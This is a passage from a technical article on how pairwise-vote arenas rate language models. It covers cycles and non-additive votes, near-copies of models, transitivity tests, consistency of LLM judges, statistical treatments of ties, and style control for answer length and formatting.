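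Arena's reweighting of votes can keep popular pairs from dominating the fit, but it can't supply votes for pairs that were never compared. When direct votes between two models conflict with chains of votes through other models, any choice of weights is still a compromise.

Voter errors can cause this kind of conflict. In the earlier example of a judge with a 20% error rate, the direct votes implied gaps of 191 points for A over B, 182 for B over C, and 234 for A over C, all far below the true gaps. An equal-weight fit changes these to 145, 136, and 280. The first two gaps therefore shrink further below their true values, while the third recovers a small part of its shortfall.

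### Near-copies of a model

Adding a model to an arena also changes which pairs users judge. If the votes are additive, adding a copy of an existing model doesn't change the other models' ratings, apart from random noise. Otherwise, the copy can widen the gaps between those ratings.

Suppose someone adds a second copy of C to the 60% cycle. B beats both copies and A loses to both, so B's average rises and A's falls. An equal-weight least-squares fit puts B 35 points above A, although A still takes 60% of the votes between them. With ten copies of C, B's lead grows to 106 points. Balduzzi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each player in the cycle beats the next about 99% of the time. One extra copy of C then puts B 2.3 logits, or 400 points, above A.

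Adding copies of one model can also shrink the rating gap between two others whose order is clear. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of B and equally many votes per pair, a Bradley–Terry fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the researchers report that the prediction falls to about 63%. Each copy adds an indirect comparison through B that suggests A is only slightly better than C, and together these outweigh the direct votes. Giving every pair equal weight doesn't help, because each copy adds new pairs.

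Arenas contain many related models, such as successive versions and different sizes. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) warn that redundancy can bias Elo-based ratings of language models, whether or not anyone intends it.

A company can benefit from submitting copies of a model even if the votes are perfectly additive. Each copy gets its own random draw of votes, which gives the company another chance to come out on top. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "lottery ticket" effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. The margins are small enough for this to matter, since the top model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place when they wrote. The effect disappears as the number of votes grows, but the shifts caused by non-additive votes remain.

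Some alternative methods are unaffected by copies of a player. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which measures each player against a mixture of opponents that is as hard to beat as possible. Copies share a single player's weight in that mixture. Lanctot and colleagues object that the result can depend on only a few tasks when researchers use Nash averaging to compare agents across tasks. They prefer a voting method called maximal lotteries, which needs only rankings or pairwise preferences. Repeated rounds of it produce a ranking, but not a gap in log-odds to compare with task success.

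### Where cycles come from

A single judge can produce a cycle by relying on different attributes in different matchups. Okahara and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work as evidence that human judgements can be inconsistent in this way. Suppose three models answer the same question. A's answer has three small mistakes and the best layout, B's has two mistakes and the second-best layout, and C's has one mistake and the worst layout. The judge overlooks a difference of one mistake and votes on layout, but notices a difference of two and votes on accuracy. A then beats B and B beats C on layout, while C beats A on accuracy. If users vote this way and judge each pair equally often, the three models get equal ratings, although C is the most accurate.

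Cycles can also arise when every voter is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the 18th-century French philosopher. Strang and colleagues illustrate it with three voters, who can just as well stand for three equally large groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model therefore beats the next with two-thirds of the votes. If voters follow their own ranking only 80% of the time, each majority falls to 60%, as in the pure cycle described earlier.

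The cycle persists even if each group's votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. If each group's first, second and third choices have strengths of 1, 0 and −1 in that group, each model wins 52.7% of the pooled votes against the next model in the cycle.

The cycle doesn't require groups of equal size. Suppose group 1 makes up 40% of the voters and the other two 30% each, and everyone votes according to their group's ranking. A then gets 70% of the votes against B, B gets 70% against C, and C gets 60% against A. If each pair gets the same number of votes, A has the highest rating and C the lowest, even though C beats A. No ranking of the three models agrees with all three majorities.

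Different kinds of prompts can produce a cycle, just as different groups of voters can. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they do on it. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on mathematics, and C, A, B on creative writing. Pooling these votes puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, each by two votes to one, even if all the users agree with each other.

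Cycles matter less when a model that does well against one opponent also tends to do well against others. Strang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions about how competitors' traits vary, the expected cyclic part of the results shrinks as this correlation grows. Large differences in general quality should produce such a correlation, because a much better model beats most opponents whatever their strengths. Cycles should therefore be more common among models of similar quality that differ in style or in the kinds of prompts they handle well.

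## How intransitive are real votes on language models?

In a November 2026 preprint, Bakshi and colleagues found that Arena votes are close to additive when the language models being compared are unrelated, but depart from additivity when the models are related. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, dating from April 2023 to August 2024.

### Related models produce more one-sided votes

Before looking at any votes, the researchers sorted every pair of models into one of four groups: versions of one model (such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4), sizes of one generation (such as Llama 3 70B and 8B), other models from one lab, and unrelated models. They dropped ties and kept the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

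log-odds that A beats B = k × (s(A) − s(B)).

They set k to 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated it for the other groups. A value above 1 means that votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' strengths predict. With k = 1.37, a predicted share of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation | Pairs (2024) | k in the 2024 votes (95% interval) | k in the 2025 votes (95% interval) | Slope of direct on indirect log-odds (2024) |
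|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.28 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.23 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (by definition) | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 |

The last column comes from a simpler check. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the log-odds in the direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Additivity predicts a slope of 1, and the slope for unrelated pairs is almost exactly 1. In the related pair of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, however, the 70B model won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive direct votes, while results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. These percentages correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 rating points.

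The 2025 results, from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, point in the same direction but are much weaker evidence because they rest on a thirteenth as many votes. The interval for versions includes 1, and the other two intervals either barely exclude 1 or touch it. A joint test of all three multipliers, on a slightly larger set of pairs, still rejects plain Bradley–Terry (p = 0.004).

The multipliers hardly changed (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13) when the researchers gave every model a separate strength for each week. Timing could have affected them because Arena shows a new model often just after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, and both voters and models change over time. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Counting ties as half wins has a larger effect, lowering the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

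These failures of additivity don't involve cycles. Since k is always positive, it can change the size of a gap but never reverse it, so the stronger language model still takes more than half the votes in every matchup. The researchers also tried a statistical model that can represent cycles, using four extra numbers per language model. It reduced the prediction error on votes held back from the fit by at most 0.02%, and it did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the fit. Cycles may still exist, but any that do are too small or too irregular to help predict new votes.

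The multipliers also leave the leaderboard almost unchanged. In a version of the model that also allows for ties, ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 points at most. No language model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. Votes between unrelated models largely determine the ratings because they make up about 89% of the total.

The error matters more to a company measuring how much a new version improves on the old one. On held-out votes, plain ratings underestimated the size of the log-odds between related models by about 9%. In simulations based on the fitted model, win rates between two related models were off by about 2.5 percentage points when predicted from votes against other opponents, no matter how many votes there were. With votes that compared the two models directly, the typical error fell to 3 points after about 260 votes and kept falling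 with more.

### Why near-copies are easier to separate

Economists and psychologists have expected this pattern since at least 1960, when Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them compares only the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more consistently than its overall appeal would suggest. Taste matters more when the choice is between different kinds of music.

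Correlated noise is one way to describe this mathematically. Suppose that a voter's impression of each answer is the model's strength plus a random deviation, and that the voter picks the higher total. The deviation might reflect how well the prompt suits the model or whether the voter likes its style. If each deviation has variance σ² and the two have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1−ρ). Whatever the two models share cancels out, so the same gap in strength stands out more clearly. If unrelated models have correlation ρ₀, then

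k = √((1−ρ₀)/(1−ρ)).

The multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 if unrelated models have no correlation, and to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44 if unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3. The formula is exact for normally distributed noise and approximate for the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry.

Bakshi and colleagues found such correlations in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from several models on one screen. After allowing for each model's average, ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. However, the 0.50 is based on only two pairs of versions.

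Votes were also more one-sided when the wording was more similar. In the 2025 data, each standard deviation of similarity raised the multiplier by 12%. Once the researchers accounted for wording, information about model families did little to improve the predictions. In a smaller 2024 dataset, family information still improved the predictions after the same adjustment.

We can't tell from the Arena votes where the correlation comes from. Voters may compare similar answers more closely, or people who like one of a lab's models may also like its others. Related models may also do well and badly on the same prompts. The multipliers remained above 1 when the researchers sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate strength for each topic, but prompts within a topic still vary a lot.

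An experiment with four language-model judges gave some support to the explanation based on differences between prompts. When a near-copy of one model replaced an unrelated third answer, the log-odds of choosing the other model over the copied one rose by 0.10 across all prompts. Within individual prompts, the average rise was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero. But two of the four judges showed a clear effect within prompts, so differences between prompts may not be the whole explanation.

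### The limited-attention account

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models voters who notice some differences more easily than others. In this model, the log-odds of a vote equal a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in quality and an attention multiplier. The multiplier is high if one answer is incoherent and low if finding the flaw takes careful checking. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and voters didn't notice. Votes alone can't separate these cases, because a true gap of 0.2 logits with a multiplier of 1 gives the same votes as a true gap of 1 logit with a multiplier of 0.2.

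On this account, votes should be close to even when two models are hard to tell apart. Near-copies seem to be a clear case, yet Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between them are further from even than the models' strengths imply. The multipliers still exceed 1 when ties count as half wins, so dropping ties does not fully explain this result, even though voters who see no difference can call a tie and related models do tie more often.

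The finding doesn't rule out limited attention altogether. Similar wording might make the remaining differences easier to spot, which would give near-copies a high attention multiplier. But without an independent way to tell which differences are easy to notice, this explanation could fit almost any pattern of votes.

People can differ in how steeply they respond to the same difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The steepest response was six times as steep as the shallowest. If Arena voters also vary in this way, and people with different sensitivities judge different pairs, additivity would fail. However, the experiment used a visual task with a correct answer, so the result may not apply to Arena votes.

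### How much of the vote no rating can explain

Xing also tested additivity on Arena votes without information about model families. The test used 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, each with at least 100 votes. The cyclic remainder (the part of the log-odds that no set of ratings can reproduce) made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Noise creates some remainder even when additivity holds, and it averaged 2.5% in 2,000 datasets simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. Few of those datasets reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The evidence against additivity was weaker when ties were counted as half wins (p = 0.06).

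The paper's rough estimate of the misfit beyond noise is 0.0013 bits per vote. According to its approximation, the misfit is one-eighth of the average squared remainder once bits are converted to natural units:

0.0013 × 0.693 × 8 ≈ 0.0072, and √0.0072 ≈ 0.085 logits.

The typical error in a matchup is therefore about 15 rating points, which moves the expected vote share in an even matchup by about 2 percentage points up or down. No cycle of three models could be distinguished from noise, so the result is evidence against exact additivity but not evidence that any cycle exists in which each model beats the next. The test also pooled votes across prompts and voters, and pooling across either could produce the remaining error even if voters had unlimited attention.

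### Language-model judges on single answers

Arena votes can't show whether an individual judge is consistent, because each prompt normally gets one vote on one pair of answers. A language-model judge can compare every pair of answers to the same prompt.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two LLM judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They call a set of three verdicts hard non-transitive if no ranking is consistent with all three. Soft non-transitivity is the distance between the judge's probabilities and those that additivity implies, so it can be large even when the verdicts are consistent with a ranking.

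With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced hard non-transitivity, depending on which three models it compared. The highest rate came from three models of similar strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rates were 20.9% to 22.9%.

These rates depend heavily on how near-ties are counted. The researchers treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so if A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C, the result counted as a violation. When they removed this rule, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, was therefore not clearly more prone to strict cycles, although its soft non-transitivity was about twice as large.

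Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, explains many of the violations. Swapping the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions, while GPT-4-Turbo was more stable. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three similar models, 68 instructions produced violations. Only one of these was among the 217 instructions for which swapping the answers changed none of the three verdicts. Averaging the two orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering reduced position bias but more than doubled the number of violations, to 153.

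*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges of answers to questions that need an explanation of several sentences. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. A set of three answers is testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the judge prefers B to both A and C, neither verdict on A and C can create a cycle. If the reported rates are shares of the testable sets, a judge that chose at random would violate transitivity in 50% of them.

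The three judges each matched human preferences 68% to 69% of the time, but their violation rates differed by a factor of three. A judge's agreement with people on single pairs is therefore a poor guide to its consistency across pairs. Most questions in the test sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and people wrote many of the answers, so these rates describe how models judge answers, not how often preferences between language models form cycles.

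### Why cycles mostly disappear in averages

A rating depends on vote shares over many prompts, so cycles on single prompts can cancel out. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow some ranking on 90% of prompts and form cycles on the other 10%. On the prompts without cycles, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60%, and A beats C 69.2%, as additivity requires.

| Direction of the cycles | A over B | B over C | A over C | A over C if additive |
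|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each direction | 59.0% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 67.4% |
| All A over B, B over C, C over A | 64.0% | 64.0% | 62.3% | 76.0% |

If the cycles run equally often in both directions, each pair splits the votes on the cyclic prompts evenly, so the three gaps shrink slightly and additivity barely changes. If the cycles all run in the same direction, additivity fails badly, but A still beats C overall. The models would form a cycle overall only if more prompts were cyclic or the models were closer in strength. Models can also form a cycle in the averages even when no single prompt produces one, as in the earlier example with coding, mathematics and creative writing.

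Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and found no hard non-transitivity in any of the 1,140 sets of three models among their 20. Soft non-transitivity remained but was small. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with 68%. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have taken 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it took 72%, a difference of about 33 rating points. A cycle between Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus appeared when the researchers used only one verdict per comparison, with the two answers in random order. Some cycles in automatic rankings may therefore come from avoidable error.

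Comparing every model with a single baseline gives these errors more influence on a ranking. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models served as the baseline, although sampling noise would also make closely matched models swap places. The researchers instead compared every model with every other in a round robin and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. With adjustments for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. They also devised a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it chooses informative opponents for each new model, and it performed almost as well. These results concern only ranks, so they don't show whether the estimated gaps between models became more accurate.

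### The limits of testing for transitivity

Most statistical tests assume transitivity holds and reject it if the votes strongly conflict with it. A failure to reject may only mean there are too few votes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 52% of the votes. With 100 votes per pair, each observed share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a test would usually miss the cycle.

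Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the starting assumption by taking as the null hypothesis that transitivity fails somewhere. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the votes provide enough evidence against a violation in every set of three models. For each set, the test measures how badly the votes fit a cycle in each direction and takes the smaller misfit. The test statistic is the smallest of these values over all the sets, so a single unclear set prevents rejection. Rejection at the 5% level requires a statistic above about 4.23.

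The test's power depends on how far the vote shares are from 50%. For three models spaced 100 rating points apart, the shares are 64%, 64% and 76%. If the votes matched these shares exactly, 27 votes per pair would be enough to reach the test's threshold. For three models spaced 7 points apart, the gap between the top two on Arena in November 2026, the shares are about 51%, 51% and 52%, and each pair would need about 5,300 votes. Reliable detection would take more votes in both cases, since random variation would often leave the statistic below the threshold.

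Arena averaged roughly 100 votes per pair at that time, spread very unevenly, but Toyoda's method requires the same number for every pair. The paper leaves uneven and incomplete designs to future work. A test of this kind is therefore least likely to confirm transitivity among the leading models, whose order gets the most attention. Even a positive result would establish only weak stochastic transitivity, not additivity.

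### How much compression intransitivity can explain

Between unrelated models, direct votes and votes against shared opponents imply nearly the same gaps, so failures of additivity cause almost no compression on average. Between related models, the gaps in plain ratings are about 92% (1/1.09) of the log-odds in direct votes. For two versions of one model, that could fall to about 73% (1/1.37) if the ratings came entirely from votes against unrelated opponents. By comparison, the 20% error rate in the earlier example shrinks every gap to 60% or less of its true size.

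These percentages compare some votes with other votes, so they can't show compression that affects every matchup equally. If the log-odds in all votes were half the corresponding gaps in task success, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C would still equal those for A over C, and the ratings would pass any test of additivity. In Xing's model, votes are compressed this way when attention is low but equal for every pair.

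If voters erred at a fixed rate, large gaps between models would shrink proportionally more than small ones, so the gaps would no longer add up. Suppose A is 1.2 logits stronger than C, B is 1 logit stronger than C, and voters err 20% of the time. Direct votes between A and B then give log-odds of 0.120, but their results against C imply only 0.099, so the direct gap is 1.21 times the indirect one. Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 1.08 for the fifth of unrelated pairs with the closest ratings. Voter errors would push the slope above 1, but other departures from Bradley–Terry could also do so. If Arena's gaps are only half as large as the gaps in task success, most of the shrinkage must come from something that reduces nearly all gaps by a similar proportion, as counting ties as half wins can.

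## What does a tie between two answers mean?

Voters on Arena often decline to name a winner. Of the 1.8 million votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined, 18.7% were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". How a rating program should treat these votes depends on why voters cast them.

### Four readings of a tie

| Why the vote was a tie | What the tie implies about the gap between A and B |
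|---|---|
| The two models are equally strong | The gap is small, so their ratings should move closer together |
| The prompt was so easy that both succeeded | Nothing, so the gap should stay as it is |
| The prompt was so hard that both failed | Nothing, so the gap should stay as it is |
| The judge saw no difference or did not try | Nothing if the judge ties at random, but a small gap if the judge ties whenever two answers seem close |

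The first reading comes from chess, where a draw against a much stronger player is an achievement. Under Elo, a player rated 100 points above their opponent has an expected score of 0.64, and a draw counts as 0.5. With a step size of 32 points, a draw therefore moves 4.5 points from the favourite to the opponent. This makes less sense when a user asks two language models for the capital of France and both say Paris, because a much weaker model would also have tied.

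Careless ties are easy to deal with by dropping all ties. If a fifth of voters press "tie" without reading, this removes their votes and leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged. Counting each tie as half a win for each model instead shrinks most gaps between models by about a fifth.

### The same votes under each treatment

Suppose raters compare models A and B 1,000 times. A wins 400 votes, B wins 250, and 350 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, A's share is 57.5% and it leads by 53 Elo points. If ties are dropped, A has 61.5% of the remaining votes and leads by 82 points.

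The alternative is to give ties a probability of their own. The Davidson model, from 1970, assigns a weight to each outcome, where d is the gap between A and B in logits:

- A wins: e^(d/2)
- B wins: e^(−d/2)
- tie: ν

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. A larger ν makes ties more common. The ratio of the first two weights is e^d, so the decisive votes still follow the Bradley–Terry model. For these 1,000 votes, d is ln(400/250), or 0.47, and ν is 350/√(400 × 250), or 1.11. The gap is again 82 points.

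The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that the judge perceives the true gap d plus random noise, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold η. The log-odds that A wins, rather than loses or ties, are then d − η, and the log-odds that B wins are −d − η. The votes give −0.41 for A (400 wins against 600 losses or ties) and −1.10 for B (250 against 750). Solving for both unknowns gives η = 0.75 logits and d = 0.35 logits, or 60 points. The same judge would produce this gap without a tie button.

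If the Rao–Kupper account is right, dropping ties exaggerates the gaps between models, because it keeps only the votes in which the judge perceived a clear difference. When equally strong models tie on a share t of votes, dropping ties multiplies small gaps by 1 + t, and counting each tie as half a win for each model multiplies them by 1 − t². With t at 35%, the factors are 1.35 and 0.88, so counting ties as half wins is more accurate than dropping them.

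With a single pair of models, Davidson's gap doesn't depend on the number of ties. That changes on a leaderboard where all pairs share one ν. Suppose a second pair has 200 wins, 125 losses and 675 ties, and that the program keeps the ν and the threshold from the first pair:

| Treatment | Lead with 400 wins, 250 losses, 350 ties | Lead with 200 wins, 125 losses, 675 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 53 | 26 |
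| Ties dropped | 82 | 82 |
| Davidson | 82 | 41 |
| Rao–Kupper | 60 | 24 |

When the tie parameter ν is fixed, the gap estimated by Davidson's model depends only on wins minus losses as a share of all votes, and so does the half-win rule's result. Under both methods, the extra ties therefore count as evidence that the second pair is closer, which would be wrong if those ties came from easy prompts.

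### The ties of a perfect judge

The Davidson model has an exact connection to task success. Take the ideal arena from earlier, with its perfect judge, and suppose that every task is equally difficult. Let m be the average ability of the two models minus the difficulty of the tasks. Under the Rasch model, the four possible outcomes have these weights:

- only A succeeds: e^(d/2)
- only B succeeds: e^(−d/2)
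- both succeed: e^m
- both fail: e^(−m)

This is a Davidson model with ν = e^m + e^(−m), and d is the true gap in task-success log-odds. ν is smallest, at 2, when the difficulty of the tasks equals the models' average ability, and it grows as the tasks become easier or harder.

A single ν for all pairs is therefore wrong even with a perfect judge. ν is 2.04 for two models that complete 60% and 50% of tasks, but 29.9 for two that complete 99% and 90%. A program that used 2.04 for both pairs would estimate a gap of 63 points for the second pair, when the true gap is 417. Dropping ties gives the correct gap for both pairs.

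A single tie parameter also fits Arena votes poorly. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both classic models to about 1.4 million votes on 129 language models and found errors of more than 10% on ties. When they let the tie parameter vary by pair, as the sum of a contribution from each language model, the error on ties fell by two orders of magnitude. The top of the ranking stayed stable across all the statistical models they compared, but that comparison covered ranks and not the sizes of the gaps between language models.

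In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict a separate set of model ratings for each prompt. One version also predicts a tie coefficient for each prompt, so an easy prompt can have a high expected rate of ties without pulling the two models' ratings together.

### What voters' ties depend on

Tang and colleagues tested whether draws should affect ratings. They ran four rating systems on their three arena datasets, with and without updating the ratings after a draw. Skipping those updates improved the accuracy of predicted outcomes by a relative 1–3% for all four systems, even though draws were among the outcomes to predict. An accuracy of 50% would rise to between 50.5% and 51.5%. The gain is small, but if draws were good evidence that two models are equal, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

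The researchers also found that draws were 37% more common on very easy prompts than on other prompts (a risk ratio of 1.37), and 35% more common on highly objective ones (1.35). If 33% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 45% would be draws on very easy ones. This fits the idea that many draws happen because both models succeed. However, the labels came from one language model, which rated 3,000 prompts, and its ratings may not match what voters find easy. Easy questions may also lead to short, similar answers that give voters little to choose between.

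The frequency of ties had almost no relation to how close the two language models' ratings were. The classic Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both predict more ties when ratings are closer, but the predicted effect is weak over the range of gaps that matters most on a leaderboard. With the parameters from the 1,000 votes above, both predict that 36% of votes between equally rated language models will be ties. At a gap of 200 points, Rao–Kupper predicts 27% and Davidson 32%. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a strong threshold effect than against Davidson.

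What the judge is asked matters a great deal too. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, with a tie allowed on each:

| Criterion | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 13.8% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Safety | 94.6% |

The answers were the same in every row, so a tie can't depend on the two models alone. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the ties, because annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and wrote a reason for every judgement. In at least 58.6% of pairs (72.4% minus 13.8%), the annotator must have found the answers equally truthful but still chosen an overall winner.

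Tie rates for overall quality ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. Both the answers and the annotators differed between languages, so either could explain the range. If groups of arena voters differ this much in how readily they call a tie, counting ties as half wins would shrink the gaps between models' scores more in some groups than in others.

### Why related models tie more often

Comparisons between related models produce more ties, and their decisive votes are more one-sided. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, 43% between different-sized models of the same generation, and 35% between unrelated models. This seems at first to conflict with Tang's result, since related models tend to have similar ratings.

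The two findings are compatible if ties depend on how similar the answers are rather than how close the models' ratings are. Bakshi and colleagues grouped pairs of models into four bands by rating gap. Within every band, models of different sizes from the same generation tied more often than other pairs, and different versions of a model did so in three of the four. Pairs whose answers had more similar wording also tied more often.

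Shared successes and failures, mentioned earlier as a possible cause of the one-sided votes, could explain the extra ties too. Suppose A completes 60% of tasks and B completes 50%, with a perfect judge:

| | Successes independent | Successes overlap more |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 30% | 20% |
| Only B succeeds | 20% | 10% |
| Ties | 50% | 70% |
| A's lead with ties dropped | 70 points | 120 points |
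| A's lead with ties as half wins | 35 points | 35 points |

When two models succeed on more of the same tasks, both lose the same number of wins, so the ratio between their remaining wins becomes more lopsided. Dropping ties then overstates the gap in task-success log-odds, which is 70 points in both columns. Near-copies could therefore tie more often and also have a more lopsided win ratio, without any change in how well either model does.

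Modelling the extra ties between related models helps to predict ties but does little to identify winners. When Bakshi and colleagues let only the tie rate depend on how two models are related, their predictions of all outcomes (wins, losses and ties) between related models improved, but their predictions of which model wins a decisive vote stayed the same.

### What "both are bad" votes add

A voter can choose "both are bad" even when one answer is much better than the other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* models the voter as having a minimum standard and rejecting both answers if even the better one falls short. Counting that vote as half a win for each model treats a judgment that both answers are inadequate as evidence that they are equally good.

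Ratings also discard the information such votes contain about absolute performance. In the ideal arena, wins and losses give the ratio of the models' odds of success. If their successes are independent, the number of tasks both complete divided by the number both fail equals the product of those odds. For the models at 99% and 90%, the ratio is 11 and the product is 891, since both succeed on 89.1% of tasks and both fail on 0.1%. The ratio and product together determine both success rates, but a rating gap reflects only the ratio.

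Frick and colleagues use this information in what they call a grounded Rao–Kupper model. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero and sets

probability of "both are bad" = 1 / (1 + e^(A's strength) + e^(B's strength)).

If both models have a strength of 0, a third of votes should be "both are bad". If both have a strength of 1, the share falls to 15.5%, and at 2 it falls to 6.3%. Adding the same amount to every strength therefore changes the predictions, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model.

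On Arena, "both are bad" votes track quality to some extent. In the study of pickier voters, they made up 20.4% of votes on the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% on the strongest third. But their share also rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. Controlling for prompt language, content and difficulty barely reduced the trend, which also appeared among the same voters over time. The votes can't show whether people raised their standards or examined answers more closely, but either change would move the zero point of a grounded rating.

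The drift can even narrow the gaps between ordinary ratings. In 2024, "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes stayed at about 66.5%. At that rate, if the share of decisive votes fell from 70% to 56%, the stronger model's lead would fall from 82 to 65 points with ties of both kinds counted as half wins, but would stay at 119 with ties dropped. The researchers suggest asking voters for a forced choice and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable, so that one button would no longer record both judgements.

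### Which treatment comes closest to task success?

In an ideal arena, where the judge is perfect and the models succeed independently of each other given their abilities and the prompt's difficulty, dropping ties recovers the exact gap between two models' log-odds of task success. A Davidson model estimates the same gap if its tie parameter, ν, can vary with the pair of models and the prompt, and it can also use the ties to estimate difficulty. Counting a tie as half a win for each model is better only if ties occur mainly because the judge calls a tie when the difference between answers falls below a threshold, and the aim is to predict which answer the judge would pick if ties weren't allowed. Those picks may not match task success.

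Real voters call far fewer ties than a perfect judge would. Suppose model A completes 90% of tasks and model B completes 80%, independently. Both succeed or both fail on 74% of tasks. If voters call a tie on half of these and pick a winner at random on the other half, A wins 36.5% of votes, B wins 26.5%, and 37% are ties, close to the tie rate on Arena.

| Treatment | A's lead in points |
|---|---|
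| Half a win each | 35 |
| Rao–Kupper | 41 |
| Ties dropped, or Davidson with its own ν | 56 |
| True gap in task success | 141 |

Dropping ties comes closest to the models' true gap in task success, but it recovers only 40% of that gap. The rest is lost because raters chose a winner on tasks where the models did equally well, and no treatment of ties can identify those votes. Related models are an exception, because their successes overlap, which can make votes overstate the gap.

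## How much do length and formatting move ratings?

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Arena and the Claude models so low. The method adapts length-controlled AlpacaEval, in which Dubois and colleagues had used a regression earlier that year to correct automatic judges' preference for long answers. According to Huang and colleagues, the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. In August 2025, Arena switched the search leaderboard's default to plain Bradley–Terry, without style control, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

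### How style control works

For each vote, a program measures four features of both answers: the length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It then calculates a relative difference for each feature:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count).

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and the same for answers of 800 and 400, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses the difference itself, so 20 extra tokens count the same whether the answers are short or long. It then applies a curve that flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones.

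Next, the program standardises each feature, which means that it measures the differences in units of their standard deviation over all votes. It adds the standardised differences z to the Bradley–Terry formula, each with its own coefficient γ:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

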